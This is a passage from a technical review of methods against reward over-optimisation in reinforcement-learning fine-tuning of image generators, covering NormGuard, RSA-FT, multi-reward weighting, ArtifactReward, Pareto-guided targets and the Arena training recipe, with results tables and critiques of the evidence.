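Two VLM judges, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-4.1, preferred images from models trained with NormGuard to images from the same models trained without it in seven combinations of generator, algorithm and reward. For Stable Diffusion trained on PickScore with DiffusionNFT, GPT-4.1 chose NormGuard 67% of the time and the baseline 30%. For a smaller FLUX.2 model with the same reward and algorithm, the margin was only 51% to 46%. A detector of AI-generated images rated NormGuard's images as more realistic in six of the seven combinations, and NormGuard hardly changed the rewards.

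Pan and colleagues also checked whether stopping sooner would have worked as well on FLUX.2. The baseline's realism score was 0.259 at iteration 160 and 0.240 at iteration 200. NormGuard scored 0.274 at iteration 200, with a higher PickScore than the baseline at either point. Adding NormGuard to a KL penalty with $\beta=0.001$ raised realism from 0.256 to 0.329, so the two penalties seem to prevent partly different damage. No people judged the images. The method doesn't cover Flow-GRPO, whose loss depends on probability ratios, and limiting velocity length cannot restore a requested object that the reward does not measure.

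### Smoothing the reward's gradient

To counter the sharpness they measured, Kim and Sim propose RSA-FT for methods that backpropagate through the reward. It trains on the lowest reward near an image instead of the reward at the image itself. Suppose one image scores 1.0 but drops to 0.4 after a slight change, while another scores 0.8 and stays above 0.75 after any change of the same size. RSA-FT favours the second image, whereas ordinary training would favour the first.

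Finding the true minimum for every image would take too long, so RSA-FT takes one small step against the gradient:

$$\delta=-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x,c)}{\lVert\nabla_x r(x,c)\rVert}$$

RSA-FT then computes the training gradient at $x+\delta$. It does the same to the generator, temporarily shifting the generator's parameters in the direction that lowers the reward before making the image. Each change helped on its own, and the two together helped more. Neither requires retraining the reward model.

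Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with several gradient methods. AlignProp, like DRaFT, backpropagates the reward through the denoising steps. The next table shows scores on the HPSv2 test prompts, without and then with RSA-FT.

| Training method | HPSv2 (×100) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
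| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.03 → 0.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.79 → 0.90 |

Only AlignProp shows a sign of over-optimisation here, as its PickScore fell below the starting value while HPSv2 rose. RSA-FT reversed that fall, but AlignProp had also raised the training reward much less than ReFL did, so RSA-FT may have helped partly by making a poorly tuned run work. For the other two methods, the held-out scores were already rising, and RSA-FT raised them a little more. The gains were smaller still on Stable Diffusion 3, where adding RSA-FT to ReFL raised PickScore from 22.37 to 22.41, almost the same as the untrained model's 22.40.

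Seventeen people compared images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, trained with ReFL or DRTune, another gradient method. Across the four combinations of model and method, they preferred the RSA-FT version's looks 57–65% of the time and its match to the prompt 57–68% of the time. Kim and Sim say the study was too small for definitive conclusions.

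## Combining several rewards

If training on one reward damages whatever that reward does not measure, the obvious repair is to add another reward that does measure it. Most developers combine $K$ rewards in a weighted sum:

$$R(x,c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,R_k(x,c)$$

When rewards are summed, an image that gains 0.6 on an aesthetic reward by leaving out a requested object may lose 0.8 on a checklist, so the omission lowers its total. Choosing weights that have this effect is difficult in practice, and some faults lower none of the rewards in the sum.

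### Why the weights do not set the balance

Suppose reward $k$ has standard deviation $\sigma_k$ within a group of images, and the weighted sum has standard deviation $\sigma_R$. If $A_i^{(k)}$ is the group advantage that image $i$ would have under reward $k$ alone, its advantage under the sum is

$$A_i=\sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\,A_i^{(k)}$$

The influence of a reward depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. If the OCR scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the HPSv2 scores have a standard deviation of 0.005, equal weights give the OCR reward 40 times as much influence. A developer could multiply the HPSv2 weight by 40, but the spreads differ between prompts and change during training.

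*APEX* (2026) calls this effect "variance hijacking" and reports an example on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table compares training on one reward with training on four: OCR, PickScore, DeQA and an aesthetic score.

| Training | Text accuracy | PickScore | DeQA | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| OCR alone | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 |
| PickScore alone | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 |
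| Four rewards, equal weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| Four rewards, APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

With equal weights, the generator achieved 88% of the text-accuracy gain from training on OCR alone, but only half of the PickScore gain from training on PickScore alone. APEX normalises each reward within the group before weighting it, then normalises the sum. It also adjusts the weights during training, giving more to rewards with large gradients or much room to improve and less to those that conflict with the others. With APEX, the generator achieved about 72% of each single-reward gain.

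*APEX* reports that its method did 10.9 times as well as equal weights, but that figure multiplies the four gains together, so doubling each gain would count as a sixteenfold improvement. The generator also lost some text accuracy in exchange for the other gains. The comparison tested no fixed weights except equal ones, and lowering the OCR weight might have produced a similar balance. All the results come from single runs.

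Normalising each reward separately also preserves information that is lost when their sum is normalised. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *GDPO* with two pass-or-fail rewards and two outputs. For images, one reward might check the spelling and the other the number of objects. If image A passes both tests and image B fails both, the sums are 2 and 0, and the advantages are 1 and −1. If A passes only one test and B still fails both, the sums are 1 and 0, but the advantages are again 1 and −1. With separate normalisation, the advantages are 2 and −2 in the first case and 1 and −1 in the second, so passing both tests gives a stronger signal.

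Separate normalisation doesn't always help. *GDPO* gives the example of three outputs that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, the two sets of advantages cancel exactly, although the paper presents this as a case in which its method preserves a signal. Dividing by each reward's spread within a group can also make trivial differences in PickScore count as much as real differences in spelling.

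The experiments in *GDPO* used language models, but *Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of normalisation to images whose prompts specify both the words to appear in the image and their colour. *ReCAST* (2026) instead varies each reward's weight between denoising steps.

### When the rewards conflict

Normalisation cannot help when improving one property of an image makes another worse. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the average of reward $k$ with respect to the generator's parameters. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the weighted sum changes that average by about

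$$\Delta J_k\approx \eta\sum_l w_l\, g_k\cdot g_l$$

Suppose two rewards each have a weight of 0.5, their gradients have lengths 1 and 3, and the cosine of the angle between the gradients is −0.5. The first reward changes by $\eta(0.5-0.75)=-0.25\,\eta$. It falls despite its positive weight because the second reward's longer gradient mostly determines the direction of the step.

Changing the weights may not restore the intended priorities if one reward is much easier to raise. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that a language model would often maximise the easier reward anyway. They recommend counting the easier reward only once the harder one passes a threshold. For images, a developer could count the aesthetic score only if the image contains at least 90% of the requested elements.

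### A reward for artifacts

A weighted sum of rewards cannot penalise a fault that none of them detects, whatever the weights. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPSv2 and an object detector together, the structural artifacts remained. The detector had given tied scores to most of their pairs of clean and flawed images. HPSv2 alone determines how the sum ranks those pairs, and overall it did no better than guessing.

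They therefore built ArtifactReward, which uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing its weights. The VLM answers whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes":

$$r=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

An algorithm tunes only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images. In each round, it collects images that the current prompt misclassifies, has a language model analyse the errors and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the versions that best predict the labels. The prompt started as a single vague question, and the final version lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

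ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and scored both images the same in two, for an accuracy of 80%. ImageReward, the best existing model, reached 68%. The tuning images are of the same kind as the test pairs, so accuracy may be lower on other generators' faults.

Adding ArtifactReward to existing rewards raised the realism scores that GPT-4o gave the images on the WISE benchmark. Each cell below shows the score without ArtifactReward, then with it.

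| Generator | Other rewards | Realism | Aesthetic score | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro, 1 billion | HPSv2 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| Janus-Pro, 1 billion | Detector | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.32 |
| Janus-Pro, 1 billion | HPSv2 and detector | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.32 → 0.33 |
| Janus-Pro, 7 billion | HPSv2 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 | 0.42 → 0.43 |
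| Janus-Pro, 7 billion | HPSv2 and detector | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.48 → 0.48 |

The aesthetic score fell most when HPSv2 was one of the rewards, which fits Hong and colleagues' explanation that the images lost some of their exaggerated colour. Training the larger model on HPSv2 alone lowered realism, but adding ArtifactReward raised it well above the untrained model's 0.55. On a second benchmark, however, training the small model on HPSv2 and the detector hardly changed its perceptual quality (0.448 against 0.449).

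### Targets from a prompt's own best images

A weighted sum also keeps rewarding higher scores after an image is as good as its prompt allows. To avoid this, Ba and colleagues give each prompt its own targets. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of images that no other image dominates, which are the best available compromises between the rewards.

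Before training, Ba and colleagues generate 50 images per prompt and find the Pareto front. During training, they take new images that every point on the front dominates and move their scores towards the front. They use optimal transport to choose which point each image should approach, matching images to points so that the total squared distance between their scores is as small as possible.

Suppose the front for a prompt has two points, with scores for content and looks of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9). Two new images score (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5). Matching each image with the target in the same position gives a total squared distance of $0.20+0.20=0.40$, while the opposite pairing gives $0.36+0.36=0.72$. The pairing with the smaller total pushes each image to improve most on the score where it is already stronger. Once an image reaches its target, the loss stops pushing its scores up.

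The method also removes rewards that start to damage the images. GPT-4o checks samples at regular intervals for early signs of collapse, and its judgments had 90.5% agreement with those of human experts. If it finds any signs, training drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. This removed CLIP and HPS and left ICT and HP, the team's own rewards. Training then continues with new fronts drawn from the generator's current images.

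The next table compares generators trained from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. It shows the percentage of images that score higher than the original generator's on each reward, followed by the joint domination and joint collapse rates.

| Training | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 52.5 | 90.3 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 51.1 | 52.1 | 47.4 | 83.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
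| Pareto-guided | 56.4 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 61.7 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

The equally weighted sum mainly raised HPS, and it improved fewer images on all four rewards than training on HP alone. The Pareto-guided method did better than both, but more than half of its images scored lower on CLIP than the original generator's.

Dropping the weak rewards seems to matter more than the transport step. With precomputed fronts and all four rewards, only 7.4% of images improved on every reward, fewer than with the plain weighted sum. Letting GPT-4o remove rewards raised this to 14.9%, and computing new fronts during training raised it to 17.1%.

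Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the Pareto-guided generator to the original 76% of the time, to a weighted sum 80% of the time, and to the generator trained on HP alone 61% of the time. These votes are stronger evidence than the joint rates, since the team built two of the four rewards.

### The three rewards in the Arena recipe

Ban and colleagues developed a recipe for training strong open generators on a mixture of rewards. They tested it mainly on FLUX.2-dev, using DiffusionNFT and 10,000 prompts from Arena users. Training on 100,000 unfiltered prompts gave a win rate 3.6 points lower, so they removed prompts that were vague, not in English or dependent on another image.

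The preference reward is either the Arena reward model or PickScore. The second reward is a checklist of questions about the requested content, with dependencies between questions and an average of 18 per prompt. Training a generator on both rewards can clutter its images. One prompt described toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and a generator trained on both rewards added a solid wooden horse to the table. The extra object makes the requested toy easier for a VLM to recognise, and the checklist does not penalise it.

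The third reward, for constraints, therefore checks for unwanted content. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes questions about explicit exclusions, the background, the style and unrequested objects, phrased so that "yes" means the image complies. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. Many prompts leave room for invention, though. A woman on the road or flowers beside it would be reasonable additions to "a country road in an Impressionist style". Gemini therefore labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the constraint reward applies only to the strict ones, about 31% of the training prompts. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, and "cat in red moccasins" is open. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand, and Gemini agreed with them 89.5% of the time about whether a prompt was strict.

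Ban and colleagues normalise each reward by its mean and standard deviation over the whole batch of 1,152 images, then add the results with equal weights:

$$R_i=z_i^{\text{pref}}+z_i^{\text{check}}+g\,z_i^{\text{constr}}$$

Here $g$ is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 otherwise. They then subtract the mean of $R$ for the prompt's 24 images and divide by the standard deviation over the batch. Using the batch's standard deviation instead of each group's own keeps a group of nearly identical images from getting large advantages.

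### Detectors that can only cancel a reward

Ban and colleagues examined the failures of this first run and found the garbled text and the drift towards photorealism. They then trained a second model with a detector for each fault. The text detector uses a VLM to answer a question about a single image. The style detector compares the image, in both orders, with one that the original generator made from the same prompt, and identifies which is more photorealistic. It applies only if the prompt specifies a style other than photorealism.

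The detectors act as a veto on the preference reward. If $v_i$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the preference score becomes

$$\bar z_i^{\text{pref}}=z_i^{\text{pref}}-v_i\,\max\big(z_i^{\text{pref}},\,0\big)$$

Suppose an image with garbled text on a napkin has a preference score of 1.2, a checklist score of 0.5 and a constraint score of 0.3. The veto lowers its preference score to 0 and its total from 2.0 to 0.8. If another image with garbled text has a preference score of −0.8, the veto leaves that score unchanged. An image without garbled text keeps its preference score.

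Ban and colleagues chose this design so that the generator could not earn points merely by satisfying the detectors. If clean text earned a reward, a dull image with no text could earn it too. The drawback is that when an image has a negative preference score, the veto gives the generator no incentive to correct the text.

The cut-off at zero is also somewhat arbitrary, because zero is the average preference score over a batch with 48 different prompts, and Bradley-Terry training does not determine how scores for different prompts compare. If all the images for one prompt score below the batch average, the veto never affects them, even when the best one is full of gibberish. If they all score far above average, the same fault brings a large penalty.

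### Averaging two trained models

The last step combines the model trained without detectors and the one trained with them. Both runs kept the original weights frozen and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of matrices that adjusts those weights. Ban and colleagues average the two adjustments:

$$\Delta\theta=\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta_1+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta_2$$

This requires no further training and produces a single generator, so making an image takes no more computation than before.

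The two models had different weaknesses. On 1,000 prompts, the first clearly lost to the original FLUX.2-dev 204 times and the second 234 times, but both lost on only 92 of the prompts. The averaged model won 56% of the comparisons that only the first model had lost and 40% of those that only the second had lost. Some of these wins are probably due to noise in the verdicts, since the averaged model also won 30% of the comparisons that both models had lost.

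### What each part contributed

The table shows how often two VLM judges preferred the trained model to the original FLUX.2-dev. The column headings name the judge and the preference reward used in training.

| Training | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Arena (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash, PickScore (%) | GPT-5.4, Arena (%) | GPT-5.4, PickScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
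| Preference and checklist | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| All three rewards | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| All three, with detectors | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

Adding the checklist gave the most consistent improvement. The constraint reward helped clearly in two columns and hardly at all in the other two. The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, but they raised the share of wins due to clean text from 3% to 9%. Their main benefit was producing a second model worth averaging with the first.

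For comparison, Ban and colleagues also trained a model with the multi-reward recipe released with DiffusionNFT, which uses weighted combinations of PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity and adds GenEval and OCR rewards in separate stages. This model won 29% of comparisons with Gemini as the judge and 40% with GPT-5.4. The recipe differs from their own method in its rewards, prompts and schedule, so these results do not isolate the effect of the weighted sum.

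The ablations are more specific. Each cell below shows the win rate with the alternative and then with the version in the recipe.

| Alternative → recipe | Gemini, Arena (%) | Gemini, PickScore (%) | GPT-5.4, Arena (%) | GPT-5.4, PickScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on all prompts → strict prompts only | 60.5 → 64.2 | 52.0 → 58.1 | 55.6 → 56.1 | 49.9 → 61.1 |
| Detectors on all prompts → relevant prompts only | 55.9 → 63.5 | 57.0 → 57.1 | 50.0 → 56.7 | 55.2 → 58.5 |
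| Detectors as an added reward → as a veto | 52.6 → 63.5 | 41.9 → 57.1 | 47.3 → 56.7 | 41.1 → 58.5 |
| Averaging within one run → across two runs | 64.4 → 66.0 | 56.1 → 62.6 | 54.7 → 57.2 | 56.8 → 62.3 |

The veto has the strongest support, with gains of 9 to 17 points in all four columns. Restricting the constraint reward to strict prompts also helped in every column, though by only half a point in one. When the constraint reward applied to every prompt, the generator removed harmless background detail, in one case leaving a flat white field. None of these comparisons tests separate normalisation on its own.

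These numbers come from one training run per setting, and each has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which does not include variation between runs. Ban and colleagues evaluated five checkpoints from each run on these same 1,000 prompts and reported the one that did best in Gemini's evaluation. If the five were equally good and their errors were independent, the reported one would appear about 1.5 points better than it was.

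A further test used 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2 that were not used for training or choosing checkpoints. The averaged model won 60.1%. The veto again did better than using the detectors as a reward, with win rates of 56.3% and 46.7%. The constraint reward added little, since the checklist and preference reward reached 55.6% without it. Ban and colleagues suggest that the gains shrank because these prompts are simpler than those of Arena users.

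The Arena reward model and the judge for the checklists, constraints and detectors are built on the same VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, so every reward could miss the same faults. Using PickScore instead reduces this risk because it has a different base, and it also makes the recipe easier to reproduce. With PickScore and 1,000 training prompts, the averaged model won 61.5% of comparisons judged by Gemini, close to the 62.6% with 10,000 prompts.

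### Protecting the lettering in Ideogram 4

For Ideogram 4, Ban and colleagues normalise the additional OCR reward like the others. A VLM transcribes the image without access to the prompt, and each requested piece of text then earns

$$0.5\cdot\text{exact}+0.3\cdot\text{similarity}+0.2\cdot\text{recall}$$

"Exact" is 1 if the requested text appears word for word and 0 otherwise, and recall is the share of its words found anywhere in the image. If the prompt asks for "HOT TEA" and the VLM reads "HOT TEE", the exact score is 0, the similarity is about 0.86 and the recall is 0.5. The single wrong letter reduces the reward from 1 to 0.36. This reward applies only to prompts that request text.

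The model trained on the constraint reward and the other three beat the original in 55% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 62% of those judged by GPT-5.4. Without the constraint reward, the trained model won 40% of comparisons under Gemini and 58% under GPT-5.4, so the results conflict on whether training helped. Every reported run includes the OCR reward, so the results do not show how much it helped preserve the lettering.

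### Ratings from human voters

Ban and colleagues also entered their models in Arena's public leaderboard. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 ± 14 to 1,190 with the three rewards, and to 1,202 ± 13 after averaging, though the last 12 points are within the margin of error. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 69 points means winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original model. This matches the 60.1% on the outside prompts and is well below Gemini's 66.0% on the prompts used to choose checkpoints.

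Ideogram 4 rose from 1,204 ± 4 to 1,224 ± 13, the highest rating of any open model in early September 2026. The two intervals do not quite overlap, so the improvement is probably real, but it could be as small as 6 points or as large as 33. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of direct comparisons. Commercial generators remain ahead. By late November, the eleventh-place model on the leaderboard was rated 1,296, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings.

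These votes are the best evidence for the recipe because they come from people, and neither Gemini nor GPT-5.4 influenced them. But they are less independent of the training, because most of the researchers work for the company that runs Arena, the training prompts came from Arena's users, and the Arena reward model learned from those users' votes. The ratings therefore show that the recipe pleases Arena's voters, whose requests and tastes may differ from those of other users.
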